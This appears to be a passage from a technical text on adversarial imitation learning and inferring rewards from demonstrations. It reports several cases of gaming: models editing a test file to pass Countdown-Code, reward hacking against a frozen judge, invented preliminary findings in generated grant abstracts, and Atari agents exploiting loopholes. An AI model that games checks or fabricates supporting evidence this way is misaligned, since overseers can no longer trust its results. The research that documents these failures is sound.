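Adversarial imitation trains two networks against each other. The judge, or discriminator, learns to tell demonstrations from the model's outputs, while the model, or policy, learns to produce outputs that the judge mistakes for demonstrations. Because the judge keeps training, it stops relying on a cue such as "Dear Professor" once the policy has copied it.

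*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the method, known as GAIL, for control tasks such as simulated walking. GAIL alternates between small updates to the judge and small updates to the model, instead of solving a whole reinforcement learning problem for each new guess at the reward.

1. The current policy acts, and the developer records what it does.
2. The judge takes one gradient step towards telling these records from the expert's.
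3. The policy takes one reinforcement learning step with the judge's score as the reward, under a limit on how far it may change.

### What the judge's probability measures

Let $D(x,y)$ be the judge's probability that output $y$ is a demonstration. (Ho and Ermon use the opposite convention, in which a value near 1 indicates the learner.) The judge maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_{\text{expert}}}\big[\log D(x,y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\big(1-D(x,y)\big)\big].$$

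A single output contributes $\pi_{\text{expert}}\log D + \pi\log(1-D)$ to this total. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best possible judge:

$$D^*(x,y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{expert}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{expert}}(y\mid x)+\pi(y\mid x)}.$$

With this judge, the maximum equals

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{expert}}\,\|\,m)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,m)-\log 4,$$

where $m$ is the average of the two distributions. Up to a constant factor, the two KL terms add up to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only when the policy matches the expert exactly. A policy that makes the judge's task harder is therefore moving closer to the expert. For control tasks, the distributions are over pairs of situations and actions instead of whole answers.

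The margin in Abbeel and Ng's method measures only the distance between the expert's average features and the policy's. Suppose length is the only feature, the expert's letters all have about 100 words, and half of the model's have 20 while the other half have 180. The averages agree, so the margin is zero, but a flexible classifier can easily separate the two sets. The size of a margin is also hard to interpret by itself, whereas a probability of 0.5 always means that the judge can't distinguish the expert's work from the model's.

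This flexibility makes overfitting easier. Ho and Ermon point out that matching a finite set of demonstrations exactly would prevent the policy from doing anything that isn't in the data. A large enough judge could memorize the demonstrations. Neural networks tend to treat similar cases alike, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, where it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even with few demonstrations. On the hardest task, making a humanoid figure walk, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data tested, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60%. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, moving a simulated arm to a target. GAIL did not save computation, because it needed about as much practice in the simulator as training the experts from the true reward had.

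### Why the judge has to keep learning

The best judge depends on the current policy, so its scores go out of date as soon as the policy changes. Suppose again that the expert writes polite letters 90% of the time and curt ones the rest of the time.

| Model's share of polite letters | Judge's score for a polite letter | Judge's score for a curt letter |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
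| 97% | 0.48 | 0.77 |

If the developer froze the judge from the first row, the policy would maximize its score by always writing politely, which is more often than the expert does. Too much politeness is harmless, but the policy would also overshoot on length or any other feature that happened to separate the first samples from the demonstrations. A retrained judge stops rewarding politeness once the model is polite often enough. In the last row, it even scores curt letters higher, because the model now writes too few of them. The score measures how much more often the expert would write a letter than the model would, not how good the letter is.

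*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) compares a frozen judge with one that trains alongside the model. The model was asked for plausible research abstracts on no particular subject, and the references were real biomedical abstracts. The frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was shown each generated abstract beside a real one and was told that the real ones were biomedical. The model's reward rose steadily, but 125 of the last 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. With the judge that trained alongside the model, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical and stayed about as varied as at the start. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of freezing the judge, because the frozen judge had never trained on the references.

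### Judging images

*FAIL*, published in February 2026, applies the method to FLUX.1-dev, an image generator much newer than Stable Diffusion 1.5. The demonstrations were 13,000 images generated by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one per prompt. The judge was a small vision-language model that took both the image and the prompt as input. *FAIL* tests two ways of training the generator against this judge. FAIL-PD passes the judge's gradient back through a denoising step, so the generator learns which changes to the picture would raise the judge's score. FAIL-PG uses only the score, as a reward for reinforcement learning.

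They compared both with SFT and two other methods that use the same images. One trains a reward model to prefer the demonstrations to FLUX's own images, then keeps that reward model fixed. The other, online DPO, pairs each demonstration with a new image from the current model. UniGen-Bench and DPG-Bench measure how well images follow their prompts, while HPSv3 and UnifiedReward predict human preferences.

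| Method | Steps | UniGen-Bench | DPG-Bench | HPSv3 | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | – | 51.84 | 76.74 | 8.71 | 3.297 |
| SFT | – | 58.22 | 80.34 | 9.28 | 3.306 |
| Fixed reward model, gradient | 50 | 59.76 | 81.65 | 10.18 | 3.341 |
| Fixed reward model, gradient | 400 | 57.97 | 80.35 | 8.90 | 3.256 |
| Fixed reward model, score only | 50 | 55.81 | 78.68 | 8.03 | 3.229 |
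| Online DPO | 400 | 62.83 | 84.25 | 10.73 | 3.418 |
| FAIL-PD | 400 | 62.17 | 84.14 | 10.82 | 3.394 |
| FAIL-PD | 800 | 63.38 | 84.55 | 11.17 | 3.447 |
| FAIL-PG | 400 | 64.75 | 84.59 | 11.41 | 3.444 |

Training with a fixed reward model helped for 50 steps, but by step 400 the model was no longer ahead of SFT, even though its reward kept rising. This is reward hacking, and it is a reason to retrain the judge.

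The comparison with online DPO is closer. *FAIL* attributes FAIL-PG's lead partly to false negatives. Online DPO treats even an excellent image from the model as worse than the demonstration, whereas a judge can give it a high score. FAIL-PG can also rank several of the model's own images against each other, which online DPO never does. But false negatives are at most part of the explanation. FAIL-PD also has a judge, and it was slightly behind online DPO on three of the four measures after the same 400 steps. The judge's training also labels every generated image as the model's, however good it is.

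FAIL-PG came close to its best UnifiedReward score within 50 steps, but its images collapsed when training went beyond 450. FAIL-PD learned more slowly and was still improving at step 2,000, when it reached 3.476, but its results depend more on which network serves as the judge. With a judge that saw the image but not the prompt, FAIL-PD scored 60.65 on UniGen-Bench, while FAIL-PG scored 64.23, almost as high as with the vision-language model.

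The judge can also regularize training on a different reward. Training FLUX on HPSv3 alone raised its HPSv3 score to 12.21 but left its UniGen-Bench score at 58.50. Adding FAIL-PD raised both, to 12.94 and 60.88, although FAIL-PD alone did better on UniGen-Bench. All of these measures are automatic, so the results don't show how much people would prefer the images.

### A judge with eight named features

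PARED, a method by Wiliński and colleagues, gives the judge only eight numbers about each answer: a helpfulness score, a harmlessness score, the shares of five topics, and the length. The judge is a logistic classifier on these features, their squares and their products, which gives it 44 coefficients that a person can read. It can't learn to recognize the greeting "Dear Professor" because no feature records it.

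However, two of the eight features, the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, already contain judgements of quality from Gemma-3-27B, a much larger model than the one in training. The demonstrations come from GPT-5.1, which answered prompts from Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers, some for adults and some for children. Each audience has its own judge. The table shows how often another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, preferred the trained model's answers to those of the original, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, excluding ties.

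| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED from the original model | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| PARED after SFT | 85.8% | 65.5% |
| Gemma's two scores as the reward, from the original model | 72.4% | – |
| Gemma's two scores as the reward, after SFT | 73.8% | – |
| DPO with the model's own answers as negatives, after SFT | 82.0% | – |

With 4,000 demonstrations, SFT beat PARED from the same starting point, but PARED improved the model further after SFT. With 500 demonstrations, PARED did better than SFT from either starting point, although the confidence intervals overlap slightly.

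Without SFT, PARED did no better than maximizing the average of Gemma's two scores, which requires no demonstrations. Its success without SFT may therefore come from Gemma's judgement rather than the expert answers. After SFT, PARED was 12 percentage points better than Gemma's scores alone, which suggests that the judge had learned something from the demonstrations about how to use the scores. But when Wiliński and colleagues trained a different model, Gemma 3-4B, PARED reached 61.8% after SFT, while the two scores alone reached 75.9%.

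The readable coefficients helped to show that a judge fitted once and then frozen gave longer answers higher scores, so the model could raise its score by writing more. During training against this judge, the SFT model's average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the frozen judge scored a demonstration above one of the model's answers only 7.6% of the time, and the model's win rate had fallen to 58.1%, far below that of SFT alone. When the researchers refitted the judge regularly, answers stayed near 648 tokens and the win rate was 85.8%.

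Removing length from the features worked almost as well. The frozen judge then reached 83.7% after SFT and the refitted one 84.6%. Without SFT, removing length raised PARED from 72.1% to 84.6%, well above SFT's 79.0%. Leaving out one misleading feature mattered more here than refitting the judge, but the researchers identified that feature only after examining the failure.

PARED also shows that recognizing an expert's answers is different from ranking a model's answers. In a separate test, its judges ranked a demonstration above an answer by another model, GPT-OSS-20B, 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. But when they picked the best of 16 answers by that model, the chosen answer beat a random one in only 58.2% of comparisons. Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the 16 answers were too similar for the choice to matter much.

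### Learning to reason from answers alone

Demonstrations often contain an expert's answer but not the reasoning behind it. SFT on such demonstrations doesn't teach the model how to reach the answer. A judge can help because it needs only the final answer. The model generates its own reasoning before answering, and reinforcement learning strengthens the reasoning that leads to answers the judge accepts.

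Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, use a single language model as both policy and judge. Their method, RARO, shows the judge an expert answer and a model answer to the same question. The judge reasons about them, then picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. Without the tie option, the judge would have to guess when the two answers are equally good, and the policy would learn from noise. In one of the better settings, the judge gets a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0.55 for a tie, so it should declare a tie unless it is more than 55% sure which answer is the expert's. If it declares a tie for every sample, all the samples get the same reward and the policy doesn't change.

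The table compares RARO with reinforcement learning from a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct. Countdown is a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24.

| Method | Countdown, 1.5-billion-parameter model | General mathematics, 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0% | 44.2% |
| SFT | 40.7% | 42.3% |
| DPO with the model's own answers as negatives | 40.4% | 36.9% |
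| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% |
| Verifier | 57.7% | 66.2% |

RARO nearly matched the verifier on Countdown, where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. It was further behind in general mathematics, where checking an answer often means solving the problem. Judges do better when judging is easier than producing, which fits the explanation Swamy and colleagues gave for the advantage of separate reward models. RARO's judge could also rank the model's own answers in mathematics, and using it to pick the winners in a knockout tournament between 16 answers raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 41.3% to 53.6%.

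Bou and colleagues published a related method, RAL, in October 2026. Their judge is a separate model, which can be much larger than the model being trained. It takes one answer at a time and outputs a single token, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one. The probability it assigns to A is the reward. They tested RAL on multiplying four-digit numbers, on working out a molecule's formula from a text description of its structure, and on Countdown-Code, a version of the Countdown puzzle in which the model writes its solution into a Python file.

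| Training | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | Molecular formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.5% | 44.9% | 94.5% |
| RAL, judge the same size as the model | 86.1% | 71.8% | 77.3% |
| RAL, larger judge | 94.9% | 87.8% | 81.6% |
| Verifier | 93.8% | 85.8% | 67.9% |

The models in training had 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and their larger judges had 4, 32 and 32 billion, respectively. On Countdown-Code, the larger judge was about 19 times the size of the model. Smaller judges on that task stopped helping or made the model worse as training went on, while larger ones kept improving it. Training time also mattered. In multiplication, judges with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters nearly matched the verifier after 2,000 steps and closed the gap by step 3,000. On Countdown-Code, the 32-billion-parameter judge overtook the verifier after 4,000 steps.

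Bou and colleagues trained RAL for longer than the models that learned from a verifier, and RAL's leads in multiplication and Countdown-Code are within the margin of error. The results show that a good judge can match a verifier, but not that models learn faster from the judge. The judge did have an advantage on molecular formulas. When every answer in a group is wrong, a verifier gives no signal, but the judge can still score one answer above another.

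SFT's score of 0.5% on multiplication is weak evidence about imitation in general, because the SFT model had to give the product without writing out any intermediate steps. SFT did much better than RAL on molecular formulas, which a model can apparently learn to produce directly.

The judge also had information beyond the reference answers. On Countdown-Code, its prompt stated the rules for a valid solution, and it received only the arithmetic expression and whether the model had changed the test file. For multiplication, the prompt described the references as exact products. The judge still had to work out whether an answer was correct, but it didn't have to learn from the references that correctness was the criterion.

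### Keeping the two sides in balance

A judge that is almost never wrong gives all of the policy's outputs nearly the same low score, which provides little signal about which were better. If the judge is too weak, it gives high scores to outputs that exploit its mistakes. Most techniques that make adversarial training work either keep the judge between these extremes or keep it from forgetting what it learned earlier.

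Bou and colleagues skip the judge's updates while its recent accuracy is above a threshold, 90% in multiplication and 75% on Countdown-Code. After a fixed number of skips, they update it anyway so that it keeps up with changes in the policy. They also penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point, and give malformed answers a reward of zero without passing them to the judge. *FAIL* instead freezes the generator for the first 25 steps, so that the judge has had some training before its scores are used. It also starts from an SFT model and includes the expert's images among the generator's own when updating the generator.

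If the judge forgets how to detect an old trick, the policy can return to it. Cai and colleagues saw their policy cycle through a fixed set of tricks in this way. They store all past answers and draw half of the judge's training examples from them. Removing this store lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy in general mathematics from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as SFT. Removing the judge's reasoning lowered accuracy nearly as much, and removing ties lowered it by less than 3 points.

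In their hardest experiment, on grant abstracts, Bou and colleagues also kept past answers and smoothed the reward by scoring with a second copy of the judge, whose parameters moved only part of the way towards the trained copy's at each update. The judge's accuracy on new abstracts still fell and recovered repeatedly. Cai and colleagues saw similar swings when they trained a model to write poems, though the model's scores rose overall. PARED didn't have these swings, perhaps because its judge has only 44 coefficients, which limits how much its scoring can change.

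### Why VARL adds a verifier

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) introduces VARL, which combines a judge with a verifier so that each can reward qualities the other may miss. One experiment used 22,000 human corrections to train a 7-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in Python programs. When the reward came only from tests of the program, the model learned to rewrite the code from scratch, despite instructions not to. When the reward came only from the judge, the model made small, human-looking edits, but no more of them worked than before training. The size of a human edit is visible in each demonstration, but recognizing that the edit is correct requires understanding the program.

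VARL multiplies the two rewards:

$$R(x,y) = \mathbb{1}[\,y \text{ passes the verifier}\,]\cdot D(x,y).$$

A wrong answer gets zero reward, however human it looks, and a correct answer gets more reward the more human it looks. With this reward, the share of bugs fixed rose from 50% to 65% and the edits stayed small. Multiplying correctness by the judge's score only works if the score is positive. If a correct answer got $\log D$, one with $D = 0.2$ would get $-1.6$, and the policy would do better by failing and getting zero. The probability $D$ is positive, and it is at most 1, so no single answer can dominate an update.

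The judge can also help keep a model from exploiting a weak verifier. On Countdown-Code, a model can pass by editing the test file instead of solving the puzzle. Models trained on the test result alone did this in more than 96% of cases, even with a penalty for straying from the SFT model. VARL cut the rate to 1% and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%. When most of the model's answers involve cheating and few demonstrations do, the judge can easily use cheating to recognize the model's answers. But one in ten demonstrations also involved cheating, so a perfect judge would have led the model to cheat about 10% of the time. The rate may have fallen below that partly because the judge was imperfect.

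In the same experiment, training on the judge alone barely improved accuracy, although RAL later succeeded on a version of the same task. RAL used larger judges, longer training, demonstrations without cheating, and a judge prompt that included the rules. Nobody has tested these differences separately, but RAL reached 71.8% with a judge no larger than the model, so judge size can't fully explain its success.

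Some methods use a verifier less obviously. *rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) learns a reward for each token from expert solutions, alternating between updating the reward and the policy as GAIL does. Its published algorithm also checks whether each of the model's answers is right, and seems to use only the wrong ones as negatives.

### When the judge learns style

A multiplication problem has only one correct answer, so when the model gets it right, the judge can't tell its answer from the reference. In RAL's multiplication experiment, the judge's accuracy fell towards 50% as the model improved. A Countdown puzzle has several solutions, and the judge could still often identify the model's, perhaps because the model tended to give different solutions from the references.

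Open-ended writing gives a judge many more clues, and the judge learns the easiest ones first. When Damani and colleagues trained a judge on full stories, it relied heavily on length, and the model's stories swung between long and short. They had better results when the judge saw only another model's summary of each story's plot, style and tone. As with PARED's features, somebody has to decide beforehand which properties matter, and that decision adds information beyond what the demonstrations provide.

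Bou and colleagues hope that a strong judge makes this unnecessary, because the model soon matches the superficial features of expert work and the judge then has to rely on deeper ones. They tested the idea on abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A 32-billion-parameter model wrote each abstract from the proposal's title alone, and a 235-billion-parameter model acted as the judge. Evaluators then saw a real abstract beside a generated one and tried to tell which was generated. The table shows how often they chose wrongly, so 50% means they couldn't tell the two apart. The human evaluators all held or were working towards a doctorate in a biomedical field.

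| Author of the generated abstract | Human scientists fooled | Five AI judges fooled (average) |
|---|---|---|
| RAL | 55% | 35% |
| Same model before RAL | 44% | at most 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |

The scientists did no better than chance at telling RAL's abstracts from expert ones. But they had done only slightly better than chance with the untrained model's abstracts, and the margin of error for RAL is ±9 percentage points. The change is much clearer with the AI judges, which still identified most of RAL's abstracts. They may detect differences that people miss.

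The abstracts did improve in more than wording. Bou and colleagues found that later ones had more coherent arguments, with experiments designed to rule out alternative explanations. The later abstracts also cited preliminary findings in support of their hypotheses, but the model had invented these, since it had seen only a title. Real abstracts often report such findings, so inventing them made the model's abstracts more convincing. Bou and colleagues propose giving real results to both the model and the judge, so that the judge could compare the abstract with them.

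## What good examples cannot show

Demonstrations record what an expert did but not why. For example, scientists report preliminary findings in a grant abstract because they have run the experiments, but the abstract contains only the sentences reporting them. Learning methods fill this gap with an assumption, usually that the expert chose an action because it was the best one.

### From what experts do to what they want

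Suppose the records show that a doctor prescribed drug A to a patient. To conclude that the doctor prefers A to B for such patients, a developer needs at least three premises:

1. The doctor was competent, which means knowing about both drugs and judging their effects correctly.
2. Drug B was available.
3. The doctor was trying to make the patient well, which is the goal the developer wants the model to learn.

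Competence matters most when mistakes are systematic. If the doctor occasionally picks the wrong drug at random, the right one is still the most common in a large set of records. But when the doctor follows an outdated rule, every record repeats the mistake, and more data makes the model more confident in the wrong choice.

Prescription records rarely list the other drugs a doctor could have prescribed. If a doctor prescribed drug A only because the pharmacy had run out of drug B, a method that infers rewards would infer advantages for A that it doesn't have. Developers can reduce this problem by recording which options the expert had.

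An expert's goal is harder to check, because an expert can pursue the wrong goal skillfully. A doctor may prescribe an unnecessary antibiotic to end an argument with an insistent patient. A customer-support agent may keep answers short because the company measures the length of calls. A model trained on that agent's transcripts would learn to be brief even when a customer needs a full explanation.

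An odd prescription could reflect ignorance, a shortage or a different goal, and the prescription looks the same in each case.

### When opposite goals produce the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a developer cannot separate what people want from how poorly they pursue it by observing behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, the procedure, sensible or not, that turns wants into actions. They assume that the developer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$, but knows it perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise.

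Even then, every reward function remains possible, because for any $R$, some planner ignores $R$ and produces $\pi$. The table shows a less trivial case, in which one student always picks the letter with the highest reward and another always picks the letter with the lowest.

| Letters available | Rational student (polite 2, stiff 1, rude 0) | Anti-rational student (polite −2, stiff −1, rude 0) |
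|---|---|---|
| Polite, stiff, rude | Polite | Polite |
| Polite, rude | Polite | Polite |
| Stiff, rude | Stiff | Stiff |

Both students choose the same letter from any set of options, but a model that maximizes the first student's reward would write politely, while one that maximizes the second's would write rudely. Observing people in different environments let Cao and colleagues resolve much of the ambiguity in rewards, but it wouldn't help here because these students would behave identically in all of them.

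Simplicity gives little reason to choose the rational explanation over the anti-rational one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Changing two signs turns the rational student into the anti-rational one, so the two programs are about equally long.

Some absurd explanations are probably shorter than the true one, such as that the person wants nothing and acts from habit, or wants only to do exactly what they do in each situation. A program that already describes the behaviour needs very little extra code to express either explanation. A realistic explanation also has to specify the person's biases. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann mention, the digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than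 for wine. A full account would have to include the strength of this effect for each product and person.

The claim that the true explanation is longer is a conjecture supported by arguments of this kind. The result also depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the true explanation is the shortest. But the anti-rational explanation is about as short as the rational one in any language that can express a change of sign briefly.

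Opposite goals can also lead sensible people to the same action. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice must call or fold in a poker game. She has a full house, which Bob can beat only if he holds the two remaining tens, and she calls. She may want money and have concluded that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confident play as a sign that he has them. An observer could learn more by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but interpreting that behaviour would again require assumptions about how she thinks.

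Without such assumptions, a developer can't limit the damage by being cautious. For any policy an AI might follow, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest shortfall possible for any policy under any reward function.

### Adding assumptions about the demonstrator

People often agree about what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation, and that machines need some of them too. The replies to their result are therefore about which assumptions to add.

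Ziebart and colleagues' maximum entropy method assumes that people choose better options more often and that their mistakes are random. This assumption can fail when people repeat the same mistake. Other researchers model particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the present, and infer the strength of each bias together with the preferences.

Suppose a person stays up late on nine evenings out of ten. If mistakes are random and $\beta = 1$, staying up must be worth $\log 9 \approx 2.2$ more than going to bed. But when the same person has to decide a day ahead, they choose to stay up only one time in ten. The developer can explain both by assuming that the person gives half weight to anything that happens after today. Let $g$ be the enjoyment of the evening and $c$ the cost of being tired the next day. Then

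$$g - \tfrac{1}{2}c = 2.2, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(g - c) = -2.2,$$

which gives $g = 8.8$ and $c = 13.2$. Staying up is now worth 4.4 less than going to bed.

This conclusion depends on treating the choice made in the evening as the biased one. The person may instead underestimate, a day ahead, how much they will enjoy the evening, in which case staying up could be the better choice. The data don't show which choice reflects what the person really wants, so the developer has to decide.

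A more flexible approach starts by assuming that the person's mistakes are random, then lets a model learn how the person departs from that assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this promising. They doubt that anyone could carry out another approach, which treats biases as sensible shortcuts for a mind with limited time.

### Several imperfect experts

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace the detailed model of human error with a single number. For each demonstrator $k$, the developer declares a limit $\varepsilon_k$ on how far that person falls short of the best possible policy. A reward $r$ is feasible if it respects all the limits:

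$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_k) \;\le\; \varepsilon_k \quad \text{for every demonstrator } k,$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$. Each new demonstrator adds a condition, so the feasible set can shrink but never grow.

Suppose one person writes the polite letter 80% of the time and the curt one 20%, and the developer limits the average loss in reward to 0.1. Let $\Delta$ be the reward of the polite letter minus that of the curt one. If the polite letter is better, the person loses $0.2\Delta$ on average, so $\Delta$ can be at most 0.5. If the curt letter is better, the person loses 0.8 times the difference, so it can be better by at most 0.125. A second person, who is polite 95% of the time and has the same limit, lowers the 0.125 to about 0.105, so $\Delta$ must lie between about −0.105 and 0.5.

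The range still includes zero, which would mean the letters are equally good. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the feasible reward that puts the demonstrators furthest ahead of a deliberately poor baseline policy. If the baseline always writes the curt letter, this gives $\Delta = 0.5$.

Kim and colleagues prove that sufficiently varied demonstrators can identify rewards under which the truly best policy is optimal or nearly so, even if no demonstrator comes close to it. But the developer has to know how bad the demonstrators are in order to set limits on how far each one falls short of that policy. A limit that is too low may exclude the true reward, and the proof also requires some limits to be almost exact. When nobody knows the right values, they suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while checking performance.

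The method was tested by training Qwen2.5-1.5B to score solutions to arithmetic problems. Each solution is a chain of one to five calls to tools that add, subtract, multiply, divide or raise to a power. Five artificial demonstrators each covered one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The test measured how often the trained model scored a correct solution above one with a single wrong tool.

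It did so 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five. The average over the different numbers of demonstrators was 70.2%, against 32.3% for a maximum entropy method. The maximum entropy reward did worse here than giving every solution the same score, which would count as 50%.

The result doesn't show that demonstrations alone were enough, because the new method was also given a manufactured bad example for each problem, a baseline solution with every tool replaced by "unknown". The maximum entropy method was trained only on the demonstrators' solutions. The baseline may explain much of the new method's advantage, since that method was already well above 50% with one demonstrator, when it had no second feasible set to intersect with the first.

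### Why matching the expert limits the model

A policy that matches the expert also copies the expert's mistakes, so it does no better than the expert. But if the mistakes are random slips and the expert chooses well nine times out of ten, a policy that always takes the expert's most common action can do slightly better.

Inferring a reward usually doesn't remove the limit, even though a model that knew the expert's goal could pursue it more effectively than the expert does. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) explain in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that standard methods look for a reward that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal. Suppose a driver wants to arrive quickly but doesn't know about a shortcut. A reward that makes the driver's route look best has to favour the streets on it, and a model that maximizes this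 reward will take the same streets.

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, prove that a model will outperform the demonstrations if

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\text{demonstrations}) \;>\; \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\epsilon_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is how far the demonstrations fall short of the best policy. On the right, $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest difference between the feature expectations of the trained policy and those of the best one, and $\epsilon_{\max}$ is the largest error of the learned reward in any state. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon_{\max} = 0.01$, the last term is 0.2, so the demonstrations must fall short by more than 0.2 plus whatever $\epsilon_\Phi$ adds. The condition therefore requires demonstrations that leave room for improvement and a sufficiently accurate learned reward.

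### Going further with ranked demonstrations

T-REX, the method in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations*, adds a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best. It trains a network to assign a reward to each moment of a game, so that the better of two demonstrations gets the higher total. Training uses the Bradley–Terry loss on short segments of play. Reinforcement learning then maximizes the learned reward. For example, if three runners cover 10, 20 and 30 metres, a reward for distance explains the ranking, and a model trained to maximize it may run 100 metres.

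This information comes from comparisons, since ranking 12 demonstrations compares 66 pairs. T-REX also assumes that whatever made some demonstrations better than others still matters for behavior better than the best demonstration.

D-REX, the method in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning*, produces the ranking without asking anyone. It clones the demonstrator's policy and then replaces a growing share of its actions with random ones. For Atari, the shares were 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and the cloned policy played 20 games at each level. D-REX ranks games with less noise higher and trains a reward as T-REX does. It assumes that the demonstrator is better than a random player and that more noise means worse play.

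The table compares each method with its best demonstration. The demonstrations came from partly trained game-playing agents and differed between the two papers, so the table doesn't show which method is better. Each score is the average from the best of three training runs.

| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
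| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | – | – |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of eight games. D-REX did so in six of the seven games shown and in both simulated robot tasks that Brown and colleagues tested. GAIL, trained without rankings, did worse than the average demonstration in most games in both papers.

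A method can achieve a very high score without learning to play the game as intended. In Q*bert, D-REX exploited a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points. In the same game, T-REX found a repeatable trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations, although its learned reward predicted scores poorly. In Pong, T-REX learned a reward that favoured long games with no clear winner.

The rankings for T-REX in the table came from the true scores, which a developer wouldn't normally have. When Brown and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare videos of the games, the workers' labels agreed with the scores on 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. Using these labels, T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of eight games. In simulated robot tasks, ranking an agent's later attempts in training above its earlier ones gave similar results to true rankings in most cases.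 DITTO also assumes that later attempts are better, and ranks a language model's newer answers above its older ones.

D-REX's assumption is harder to apply to text. Replacing words at random turns polite and curt letters alike into nonsense, so a reward trained on the resulting ranking would mostly measure fluency.

Correct rankings can also mislead if they omit an important comparison. Kim and colleagues construct a case with three answers in which people compare the good and mediocre answers with the bad one, but never with each other. More of the comparisons involve the mediocre answer, so the T-REX loss assigns all the reward to it and none to the best answer.

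### Boundaries that good answers leave unmarked

Ranked demonstrations also help distinguish bad policies from worse ones, which perfect demonstrations alone don't do. Brown, Goo and Niekum show that a reward can make the expert's policy optimal and still give two other policies the same score, even when one is far worse than the other. This wouldn't matter if the trained model always acted like the expert, but a model that makes mistakes needs a reward that penalizes the worst ones most.

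One user asks a chatbot, "How can I get into my car? I locked the keys inside." Another asks, "How can I get into a locked car without the owner noticing?" The demonstrations are a helpful answer to the first and a short refusal to the second. Neither demonstration shows how to respond when someone asks how to open a neighbour's car that they have promised to move. The demonstrations also don't show how much worse it would be to answer the second prompt with instructions for disabling the alarm than with a long lecture.

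How bad a violation is affects where the boundary should be. Suppose that helping an owner is worth 1, helping a thief costs $v$, and refusing is worth 0. If the user is a thief with probability $p$, the chatbot should help when

$$(1-p) - p\,v > 0, \qquad \text{that is, when } p < \frac{1}{1+v}.$$

If $v$ is 1, it should refuse when the probability that the user is a thief exceeds 50%, and if $v$ is 99, it should refuse when that probability exceeds 1%. The two demonstrations fit either value, because the first user is almost certainly the owner and the second almost certainly isn't.

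Borderline demonstrations could narrow the range of $v$. If an expert helps when the probability is 2% and refuses when it is 5%, then $v$ must be between 19 and 49. This requires an expert who judges the probabilities well and a dataset with enough cases close to the boundary on both sides. It also shows only how bad the answer the expert considered giving would be. The expert's refusals don't show whether a vague hint would have been nearly as bad as full instructions.

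Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* that demonstrations alone can't capture preferences precisely, especially in safety tasks, where the line between permissible and impermissible actions has to be exact. They train on demonstrations and comparisons together instead. But the result they cite concerns datasets with too few demonstrations, so it supports the weaker claim that learning this line from demonstrations alone takes a lot of well-chosen data.

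### Concentrating on misranked cases

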